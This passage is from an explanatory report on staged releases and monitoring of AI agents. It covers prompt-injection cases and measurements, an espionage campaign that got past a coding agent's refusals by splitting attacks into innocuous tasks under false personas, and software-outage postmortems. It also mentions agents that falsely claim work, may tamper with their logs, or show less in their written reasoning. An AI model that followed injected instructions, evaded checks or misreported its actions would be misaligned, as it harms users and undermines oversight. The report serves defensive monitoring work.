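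*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Researchers found the flaw by looking for it. Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no attack on a customer. That statement is reassuring but limited, because a company can know of an attack only if the attack left traces in its records and somebody has searched them.

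In a similar demonstration called Shadowleak, researchers attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it was connected to a Gmail account, and succeeded in every test. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software may have recorded nothing. OpenAI can see the request but may not know whether the user wanted it, while the employer can't see the request, even though it knows that payroll data shouldn't go to an unfamiliar website.

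Deliberate abuse can pass a direct check of outcomes, even though such checks work well against false reports of success. A hijacked inbox agent can answer the supplier correctly and also forward the contract to a competitor, and a check that the supplier got a reply will still pass. To catch the theft, the company has to look for actions the user didn't ask for, and it can't list all of those in advance.

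### Dividing an attack into ordinary jobs

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

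Claude is trained to refuse requests to break into networks, so the group didn't ask for a break-in. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, says the operators divided the attacks into discrete tasks and adopted false personas. Security consultants also look for weaknesses in their clients' networks, and almost anyone could ask for a file to be analysed. The OpenAI model that got past a security check had also used steps that each looked acceptable, but in the espionage campaign people planned how to divide the work.

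These operators would probably have looked like good customers in ordinary product metrics, because they gave the agent plenty of work and it completed much of it.

Judging each request separately works badly because a single request is weak evidence, even when many requests together would be strong evidence. Suppose a typical step in such a campaign is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest security tester. No company would block a customer on that evidence. But if 20 such independent steps come from the same account, the ratio is 1.5^20, or about 3,300. If the attacker spreads them over ten accounts, two per account, the ratio for each account is only 2.25.

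Even a score of 3,300 doesn't prove that an account belongs to an attacker. If attackers hold one account in 100,000, they will hold only about 3% of the accounts with that score, and the rest will belong to honest people with similar jobs. Somebody has to examine all of these accounts, and some of the honest users will be security professionals who resent the suspicion.

A developer can also make the model refuse more often, but this can make it less helpful with legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of agents without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security work more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious requests least often. A company that used complaints about unnecessary refusals as a guardrail metric would see the benefit of a more permissive model but miss the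 harm.

The campaign also shows that deliberate abuse can leave evidence in a company's records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the discovery to its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse. The team found the campaign too late for some of the targets. Anthropic banned the accounts and added new ways to flag similar attacks.

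### Two weeks of logs

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+. Users could let an app see their own profile and their friends' public information, but the bug also let the app see details that friends had shared only with those users, such as email addresses, occupations and ages. Google immediately fixed the bug and then tried to find out whether anyone had misused it.

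For most of the period, Google couldn't check whether anyone had misused the bug, because it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks to protect users' privacy, according to its *Project Strobe* post. In those two weeks, the bug had potentially affected up to 500,000 accounts, and up to 438 apps might have used the faulty connection. Google found "no evidence" of misuse but admitted that it couldn't confirm which users the bug had affected.

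The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that the 500,000 figure came from a single two-week period and that nobody could know the total. The finding of no misuse also covers only those two weeks. If a flaw goes undiscovered for a year and an attacker exploits it once at a random time during that year, two weeks of logs have only about a 4% chance of including the attack.

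Google had more information about a second Google+ bug, which it found later that year. It had introduced the bug in a software update and fixed it within a week. Google told its business customers that it was sending their administrators lists of the affected users. Short retention is less of a problem when a company discovers flaws quickly, but it is likely to discover a flaw with no obvious symptoms late.

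The maker of an inbox agent faces a harder choice than Google did. To investigate an attack months later, it would need the agent's trajectories, which contain users' private mail. Keeping them for a year would help investigators but also give attackers something valuable to steal. At a minimum, a company that reports no evidence of misuse should say how far back its records go.

Google believes the first bug appeared after the launch, when a code change interacted with the existing feature. If so, even a perfect canary of the original feature would not have caught it.

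### When the release itself carries the attack

In July 2025 an attacker used Amazon's release process to reach users of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Amazon's build system held a GitHub access token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, and Amazon automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the change to 13 July, describes the code as data-wiping, and reports that the extension had nearly a million installations.

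The attacker's code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Since the code did nothing, it presumably left no mark on the extension's telemetry. AWS learned of the change from outside security researchers. It published its first bulletin on 23 July, ten days after the attacker's change, and wrote that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". AWS updated the bulletin two days later and now says in it that the malicious code had been distributed.

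If the code had worked, a staged rollout might have limited the harm. A release to one per cent of a million installations reaches 10,000, and developers soon notice when their files disappear. But the attacker could have used the same access to copy files instead of deleting them, and the canary's metrics would probably have looked normal. A canary can show that a new version behaves much like the old one, but the company needs other checks to make sure the new version contains only the company's own code.

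### How common are prompt injections in 2026?

A canary could still be informative if attacks were so common that even a small group would meet many. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 such injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. The researchers looked for known English phrases, so they will have missed some injections.

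Few of these instructions looked like serious crime. Many came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 tried to improve or damage somebody's reputation. Nearly all were invisible to people, with only 236 in plain view. They also tended to stay in place. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy.

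Suppose 100,000 canary users have a browsing agent that reads 20 random pages a week for each of them. At eight pages per million, the agents would encounter about 16 pages with injections a week. In the researchers' tests, where models only had to summarise a page, commercial models with unpublished weights followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs. At that rate, about one injection would succeed in the canary every ten weeks, and it would probably be harmless. This is only a rough guide, because real agents don't choose pages at random and popular sites had fewer injections. Some attackers may also show the instruction only to AI agents, and a general web search wouldn't find those injections.

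Other measurements suggest that attacks are increasing. Google repeated its search on several snapshots of the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude, and it found few attempts to steal data. SmarterArticles cites data from the security company Check Point, whose detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point counts prompts rather than web pages, so its figures aren't comparable with Google's, and part of the increase could come from better detection.

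Criminals are taking an interest in indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

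Legitimate companies can also plant instructions for agents. In December 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. It had sent the prompts to combat abuse of its services, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A monitor that looks only for known criminal websites would be unlikely to flag a large cloud provider.

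A company also can't treat every suspicious phrase as an attack. When Google searched naively, most of the matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. Instructions to AI agents on a third-party web page can also be well meant. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put a note at the top of its report on real attacks asking agents not to follow the examples in it.

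### How often do attacks succeed?

The current success rates are low for the best models, but they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. These are some of the figures published in 2026:

| Model and test | Attempts | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same test | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same test, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
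| Claude Opus 4.8, general test by Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, general test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, general test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that about a fifth of attacks still failed after 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, almost every attack would have succeeded by then, so some situations must be much harder to exploit than others. An attacker will concentrate on the easy ones, and the average rate understates the danger to users in them.

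The other figures come from The Decoder, which also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and this limit applies only if future attacks resemble the ones tested. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

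Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports for it. However, Anthropic also found that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

More testing doesn't necessarily mean more protection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Khodayari and colleagues found similar repetition on the real web, where 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. A canary that blocks 10,000 attacks may therefore have been exposed to only a few different ones.

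Failed attacks can leave useful evidence. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, the commercial models explicitly pointed out the injection in about a quarter of runs. A company that recorded those warnings might learn that someone was attacking its agent before any attack succeeded. But in six runs, models of various kinds recognised the injection and followed it anyway.

### A traffic spike and a slow login

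Ordinary measurements have sometimes exposed serious attacks. Facebook noticed an unusual spike in activity on its website that began on September 14, 2018. On September 25 it concluded that the spike was an attack, and it stopped the attack within two days. The attackers had exploited a flaw in a feature that showed people how their profile looked to others. They had stolen access tokens, the digital keys that keep people logged in, for about 30 million accounts.

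Facebook noticed the attack because the attackers worked so fast that they caused a spike in traffic. The flaw had existed since July 2017. If the attackers had stolen the same number of tokens at a steady rate over those 14 months, they would have taken about 70,000 a day, which might not have stood out on a website with more than two billion monthly users. Even with the spike, Facebook needed 11 days to work out what was happening, because an attack and a popular new feature can look the same on a traffic chart.

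The other famous case involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor who had spent more than two years earning the project's trust put a backdoor into the versions released in February and March 2024. It could have given whoever controlled it access to a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March on a pre-release version of Debian, a widely used Linux distribution. He had noticed that logins were using too much computing power, and when he timed one, it took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

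Staged release worked in this case. The compromised versions had reached test editions of Debian and other distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Freund, an early user, knew how long a login should take and was curious enough to investigate a half-second delay. A company can't count on having a user like him, but it can improve its chances by giving early releases to experts and letting them inspect how the software works.

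In both cases, the attack changed something that people could already measure and that was normally stable. Agents offer fewer stable measurements. Suppose an inbox agent's tasks take a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. To detect an extra half-second on every task, with 5% significance and 80% power, a company would need about 57,000 tasks in each group, which a large canary could supply. But if the delay affects only the one task in 1,000 that someone attacks, the average rises by just half a millisecond, and the company would need 57 billion tasks per group. Repeating the task may not be an option either, because while Freund could repeat the slow login as often as he liked, a hijacked agent may be slow only once, for one user, on a task that nobody runs again.

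### How much should a quiet canary change anyone's mind?

How much a canary with no detected attacks should reassure a company depends on the chance that someone attacks during the canary and on the detection rate, the share of harmful events that the monitoring detects. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a serious weakness. If the weakness exists, there is a 10% chance that someone exploits it during the canary, and the monitoring would detect 20% of such attacks. Even with the weakness, there would be a 98% chance that the canary ends with no attack detected. If that happens, the company should lower its estimate from 50% to 49.5%.

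For a common accident that would have a 95% chance of happening and being noticed, a canary with the same quiet charts would lower the estimate from 50% to about 5%.

More users and more time help only if they make an attack during the canary more likely. A company can remove that uncertainty by running planted attacks on its own agent. If a planted attack on the suspected weakness raises no alarm and the detection rate is still 20%, the estimated probability that the weakness exists falls only to 44%, because the monitoring would have missed most successful attacks. With a detection rate of 90%, the estimate falls to 9%. Better monitoring therefore makes the absence of an alarm much more informative, provided that an attack has taken place.

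A canary release that shows no problems provides some evidence about abuse. If the early agents browse the open web, the common injections there probably aren't causing obvious damage. If they have access to users' files, nobody is deleting those files on a large scale. The clean result is much weaker evidence that no attacker is quietly copying data or waiting for more users, or that no customer is using the agent against somebody else.

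## What do past software failures show about releasing in stages?

Companies rarely publish what a canary release caught, but after a large failure they often explain how the fault got past their checks. Four of these explanations, from CrowdStrike, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Tesla, are detailed enough to show what staging did or could have done.

### CrowdStrike and the files that skipped the stages

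CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. It runs a program called the sensor on each protected computer to watch for signs of an attack. On Windows, the sensor includes a driver that loads during startup, so a fault in the driver can crash the whole computer.

Until July 2024, CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out files of detection rules that told the sensor what to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". They had to reach customers quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. After an automatic validator checked each rule, CrowdStrike released it without a canary release.

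CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a coding mistake in a detection feature added in February 2024. The feature had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The tests, and the first four rules that used the feature, all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor did not try to read the missing one.

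At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator approved the rule because it expected 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20 and crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the rule had affected about 8.5 million machines by then.

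The faulty CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, a normal share for a canary release. But Microsoft attributed the broad economic and social effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. A release to a small percentage of computers can still do a lot of harm if critical services depend on them.

Withdrawing the rule protected machines that had not yet connected but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing the crashed machines by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

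A staged rollout would almost certainly have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty rule. A crash is easy to detect because the sensor stops reporting, and these crashes came soon after the rule arrived. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of about 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike had trusted the new rule partly because the four earlier ones had worked. Each had presumably reached millions of machines, but each counts as only one trial for this kind of fault because every machine reads the same content. After four successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 53%, found by solving (1 − *p*)^4 = 0.05 (the 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials). This bound assumes that the next rule will resemble the first four.

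CrowdStrike has corrected the number of inputs and now tests every field with specific values. It releases new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with time to gather telemetry at each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

### Google Cloud and the code that never ran

Google staged the release of the code that caused its outage of 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full report. The fault was in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so every region passed without running the faulty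 code.

Two weeks later, a policy change arrived with some fields left blank. Google had released the new code gradually, but it copies such policies to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. The code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted, and crashed again in every region.

Google's engineers were at work within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Google had built a "red button" to turn off the new check, and finished applying it 40 minutes after the outage began. But in one large region the restarting servers overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google needed about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers couldn't see the problem because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud.

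Google wrote that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, because Google enables flagged features for internal projects first and then region by region. That is plausible but not certain, because the faulty code would still not have run during the staged rollout if Google had finished turning on the flag before anyone made the policy change. The rollout also needed a test policy that made the new check run, preferably one with blank fields.

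Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to copy data across regions gradually enough to detect problems. But flags are also configuration and can cause failures. A few weeks earlier, a configuration change had mistakenly disabled a feature flag in Google's computing service, causing problems that lasted 8 hours 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

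A similar failure has affected AI models. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) describes how a configuration change in February 2026 overloaded a safety filter that served all Gemini models. Customers received errors for almost two hours. Google Cloud's monitoring was able to raise an alarm, after 17 minutes, because the filter failed visibly. If the change had made the filter let everything through, customers would have received normal-looking answers and the error rate might not have risen.

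After the 2025 outage, Google also decided that Service Control should "fail open", meaning that it should accept requests when one of its checks breaks. That makes sense for a quota check, but an inbox agent that did the same when its approval check broke would spend the user's money without approval.

### Windows and the reports that engineers misread

Microsoft released the October 2018 Update for Windows 10 on 2 October, and it deleted some users' files. Microsoft first offered the update only to people who clicked "check for updates", and planned to start automatic delivery about a week later. It paused the release after two days. By then no more than a few million devices had the update, according to the ZDNet article *Microsoft halts rollout of Windows 10 October 2018 Update*, which also mentions a secondhand report of one person receiving it automatically.

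The deletion came from code Microsoft had added to remove empty duplicate folders. Windows lets people move folders such as Documents to another drive, and after the previous update some people who had done so complained about empty duplicates in the old location. In combination with another change, the new code also deleted old folders that still had files in them, as Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains. The installation could finish normally, so a count of failed updates would probably not have revealed the problem.

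Microsoft received reports of data loss from 0.01% of installations. At that rate, 30,000 installations have a 95% chance of including at least one case, so the first public stage was easily large enough to include one. On all 700 million Windows 10 devices, the same rate would have meant 70,000 people with missing files. Seekers may be more likely than other users to have moved their folders, so the true figure might have been lower. Microsoft offered to help recover the files but couldn't guarantee success.

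Three months before Microsoft released the Windows 10 October 2018 Update, a volunteer tester in the Windows Insider programme filed a report headed "Files deleted!!!!". Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* cites people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers saw such reports but mistook them for an older, harmless problem. After some updates, Windows had put people into a temporary account with an empty Documents folder while their files remained safe in their usual account. Microsoft had already added a message explaining this, so the engineers thought they had dealt with the complaint.

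Their explanation was probably right for most earlier reports, but they were wrong to apply it to new ones without checking. If each report of lost files had only a 5% chance of being genuine, independently of the others, the chance of at least one genuine case among 20 reports would be 64%. Asking 20 people to look in their usual account would have taken an afternoon.

Microsoft responded by letting testers rate the severity of a problem. Windows Central expected many testers to exaggerate, which would make the ratings less useful but wouldn't hide a serious report. Microsoft's *Improving the Windows 10 update experience with control, quality and transparency* (2019) described software that sorts about 20,000 pieces of feedback a day and looks for serious problems that few people report. Microsoft expected to find these problems within hours instead of days.

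Microsoft also skipped Release Preview, the last test group before the public, for the October update. Feature updates had usually spent about two weeks there, and the next one spent more than a month, according to Windows Central's *Windows 10 May 2019 Update to spend month in Release Preview*. The extra stage would have given testers more time to report lost files, but it would have helped only if engineers had interpreted those reports correctly.

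Even a pause of nearly six weeks did not uncover every fault. While waiting for the corrected version, users found that the update could also destroy data when they moved a file out of a compressed folder, because Windows could overwrite an existing file without asking. Testers had reported this fault months earlier too, according to Thurrott's *Windows 10 Version 1809 Suffers from Yet Another Data Loss Bug*.

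*Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) describes one of Microsoft's later safeguards, a machine learning model that chooses which devices get an update first, favouring those likely to have no trouble. This protects users, but few failures in that first group would be weak evidence about later devices, which are more likely to have problems. A company that selects its first group this way should therefore also include some devices likely to have trouble, with backups and their owners' agreement.

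### Tesla and a fault that nobody could miss

Tesla's release of driving software on 23 October 2021 is the clearest success of the four cases. Late that Saturday, it sent the software to cars in the limited early access group for Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of a driver-assistance system. By Sunday morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes the company's response to a faulty update in unusual detail. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault and wrote a correction by Sunday evening, tested it overnight, and began sending it out on Monday. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a formal recall.

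The fault occurred only when a car woke from one of two standby modes in which one of its two computer chips was asleep. The chips then failed to communicate properly, and the system could misjudge how other vehicles were moving. A short test drive might have missed the fault, but thousands of owners parked and restarted their cars overnight, so the early group soon triggered it through ordinary use.

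Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to the fault, about one for every 300 cars with the software. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The main danger was that a driver behind would run into a car that braked without reason, so some of the people at risk had not volunteered for the beta. Switching off emergency braking removed that risk but left the cars without its protection until they had working software.

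Tesla needed more than one attempt to identify the cars with faulty software, even though it had release records for them. It counted 11,704 cars in its first filing and 11,728 in an amended filing two months later. In the first filing, Tesla reported that all but 17 cars already had the correction.

The early group worked so well because each false stop was sudden, clearly unwanted, and accompanied by a chime and a message. The beta did less well with other faults, and drivers may not complain about a car that goes slightly too fast. In February 2023 US regulators pressured Tesla into recalling all 362,758 cars with the beta because it could misbehave around intersections and didn't always follow speed limits, Fortune (2023) reported. By then the group was 31 times as large as the early one.

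### Can a change pass every stage and still fail?

Tesla was the only one of the four companies to release its harmful change to a small group and stop there after the first signs of trouble. In October 2024, three months after the CrowdStrike outage, two US agencies and Australia's cybersecurity centre recommended a similar approach as a general practice. Their guidance, *Safe Software Deployment* (CISA, FBI and ACSC, 2024), advises that "all code and configuration changes" should go through defined phases. ACSC (2024) referred to the outage when introducing the guidance.

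A year later, an outage at Microsoft tested this advice. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' websites, already released configuration changes in stages and checked for errors and delays at each stage. On 29 October 2025, a bad configuration passed every check and spread worldwide. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, InfoQ (2025) reported.

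The checks ran too early to catch the fault. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that servers loaded the new configuration without trouble and crashed only later, when they cleared the old one. A change normally reached the whole world in five to ten minutes, so the rollout was over before the crashes began. Because the rollout appeared to succeed, the system also saved the bad configuration as the "last known good" version it would use for an automatic rollback. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o had also restored a faulty version.

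Staging therefore needs enough time between steps for harm to appear. Microsoft added stages, lengthened the waits and increased the total time to about 45 minutes. It also made servers finish all processing before reporting success, so that a fault of this kind shows up within ten seconds. Making a fault appear sooner can be better than waiting longer. For example, if an inbox agent might sign users up for free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, its maker could test it with a trial that lasts an hour instead of 30 days.

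Waiting longer would have stopped some of these failures but not all. A one-day pause after the canary would probably have contained the faults at CrowdStrike, Tesla and Azure Front Door. At Google, even two weeks between releasing the code and changing the policy didn't help, because nothing made the code run during that time.

People can also bypass the stages. Earlier that October, Azure Front Door's protection system blocked another bad configuration, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. The resulting failure affected about 6% of availability in Europe and 16% in Africa. Tiwari and colleagues report that clean-up work must now go through the same checks as everything else. Restarting a paused rollout can be risky too. Microsoft says in its *Azure status history* that it is changing how paused updates resume, so that they no longer start on large numbers of network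 gateways at once.

Delaying an urgent fix prolongs the harm it is meant to stop. Suppose an agent has a fault that harms 100 users an hour, and the fix has a 2% chance of harming 50,000 users if the company releases it to everyone at once. Immediate release would harm 1,000 users on average. If the company instead tries the fix on 1% of users for an hour, and an hour is enough to reveal any problem, the original fault would harm about 99 users during the delay and the fix would harm 10 on average. Staging is better here, but immediate release would be better if the original fault harmed 2,000 users an hour. The guidance from CISA, FBI and ACSC also allows companies to choose a different speed for urgent security fixes.

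### What counts as a change to an agent?

A company can change an agent's behaviour without changing its code. It might edit the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every task) or switch to another model. The agent may also gain a tool or a permission, or save something to its memory that affects later tasks. Each of these changes resembles an update to CrowdStrike's detection rules, because a small piece of text or data makes existing software do something new.

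For the inbox agent, a useful stage would have to include cases like these:

| Change | Possible new failure | What the first group has to include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt: "Reply promptly" | The agent accepts a delivery before checking the calendar | Messages that ask for a commitment |
| New model version | It reads "next Thursday" differently from the old model | Ambiguous dates and requests |
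| Updated calendar tool | It books a call in the wrong time zone | Meetings between countries |
| Permission to pay invoices | It pays the same invoice twice | Duplicate and fake invoices, planted by the company |
| Longer memory | It applies an old preference to a new contract | Accounts with months of history |

A feature can be turned on for many people and still get too little use to test it. Suppose 10,000 canary users can let the agent buy things, 1% of them save a payment card, and one in 20 of those makes a purchase in the first week. The company will see five purchases. If all five go well, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45%. To bring it below 1%, the company needs about 300 purchases without a failure, which would take more than a year at that rate. It would do better to invite people who buy things often, or to have staff make test purchases.

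Changes can also interact. The 29 October fault came from a sequence of configuration changes across two versions of Azure's software, and the flattering GPT-4o update also combined several changes. If a company runs two versions of each of the five items in the table, there are 32 possible combinations. It can't run a canary for every combination, but it can release a change to one item while keeping the other four fixed, and test again before combining changes.

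Someone other than the agent's maker may make the change, as when the random-fact tool rewrote its own description. The maker can protect against this by keeping an approved copy of each tool's description and releasing updates to that copy in stages. It can't do the same for websites or incoming mail, so an agent's behaviour can always change between releases.

Memory is even harder to release in stages, because each user's agent builds up its own. A fault that depends on months of saved preferences won't appear in a canary group of new users, whose agents have saved almost nothing. Staff accounts with long histories would be a better first group.

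### Which failures get published?

Postmortems are good evidence of how rollouts can fail, but not of how often they do. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, its canaries stop 50 bad ones, and two others cause outages. Outsiders will probably hear only about the two, and may conclude that canaries don't work. Postmortems also leave out faults that nobody notices, which can make canaries look more effective than they are. Tesla's report, the only one here that describes a success, is a partial exception because it was filed under US safety rules.

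Companies also choose what to explain in their incident reports. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, points out that Google's report does not explain why Service Control lacked protection against overload when it restarted. The post suggests that this would have been difficult to test because the system rarely runs in that state, but outsiders can only guess. Claims about what would have prevented an outage also call for caution, since nobody can rerun the event.

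The four failures were also accidents with obvious effects. Computers crashed, cloud services returned errors, documents vanished and cars braked on open roads. Even so, Microsoft's engineers misread the reports they received. Staging prompts and permissions should limit accidents for the same reasons that staging code does, but these cases offer little evidence that staging would catch an agent's less visible mistakes or stop an attacker.

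Companies could make the evidence less selective by publishing near misses, including releases they stopped at the canary stage. Guidance from CISA, the FBI and ACSC recommends that companies study near misses internally, because these offer lessons without the full damage of an incident. For an agent, a useful account would describe the change the company stopped, how many users had it, the first sign of a problem and how long the company took to act on that sign.

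## What monitoring does a partial release need?

To find an inbox agent's less visible failures, its maker will usually have to examine a record of what the agent did. The maker has to start keeping that record before the first user gets the agent, because it can't log tasks after they have happened.

### What to record

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that an agent's maker should record whole trajectories, because many failures are visible nowhere else. They list four things to record at each step: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took, and what it observed as a result. In a staged rollout, the company also needs to know which versions were running, what permissions the agent had, and how things stood afterwards. For the inbox agent, a useful log would include these items:

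| Record | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- |
| Versions of the model, the prompt and each tool's description | Did the failures begin with a change? |
| Each tool call and its full result | Did the wrong date come from the email, the calendar or the model? |
| The source of each text the model read | Did an instruction come from the user or from a stranger's email? |
| Permissions the agent had, and those it used | Could it have done the task with fewer? |
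| Each approval, with what the user saw | Did the screen show the recipient's address? |
| Final state of the outside system | Is the meeting in the calendar, and on the right day? |

An agent's closing message is unreliable, so the logging software should check the final state itself and recheck purchases and bookings a few days later.

The agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at their launch, can reveal about possible misbehaviour. A company should record the reasoning if it can, but base its alarms on what the agent did.

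An agent that can run commands might alter its own log. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes. The company can also store the log on a separate machine that the agent can't access.

The amount of evidence should depend on what the agent may do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks. It proposes setting which tools an agent may use and what evidence it must produce at each level of autonomy. The review found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings. Under the proposed rule, a company could release an inbox agent to summarise mail if it kept a simple log of tool calls, but would need to check payments against bank records before it let the agent pay invoices.

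### Single actions, whole tasks and many accounts

Checking each action separately takes few resources and can stop harm before it happens. For example, it could hold back a payment to a new recipient or an attachment addressed to someone outside the user's company. But it won't catch a repeat payment of the same invoice or an attack made up of steps that each look harmless.

A reviewer who has the whole trajectory can compare the user's request with everything the agent did. OpenAI's trajectory monitor uses this comparison to look for attempts to get around restrictions. The same method can catch an agent that claims to have read files it never opened. Huo and colleagues suggest automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and steps that keep failing, along with regular expert reviews of a sample of trajectories.

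People can examine only a small part of what a canary produces. If 100,000 users each give the agent 50 tasks a week, the canary produces five million trajectories a week. A monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 will raise 5,000 false alarms a week. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about 21 people working full time.

Teams can reduce the monitoring work by starting with actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share would be much higher for an agent that handles email.

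A company that builds an agent on another company's model has to review the agent's trajectories itself, because the model's developer often can't. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product. When another company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic receives separate requests and has no reliable way to join them into sessions.

Some harms become visible only when a company compares many accounts. One user whose agent books a call an hour late may blame a typing error, but 300 such users in one time zone point to a faulty calendar tool. Comparisons can also expose people who spread an attack over several accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of hidden links between 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The signs were identical posts, activity at the same times, names that differed only by a number, and agents that replied to themselves.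 At least one sign appeared in 13.7% of the agents, and one message had been posted 2,411 times under 136 names. These signs don't prove abuse, since one person may have good reasons to run several agents.

Giving a model all the logs at once may not be enough. In a small test, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that models missed many more attacks when the evidence was spread over several sessions, even when they could read every message.

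### Finding patterns without reading everyone's mail

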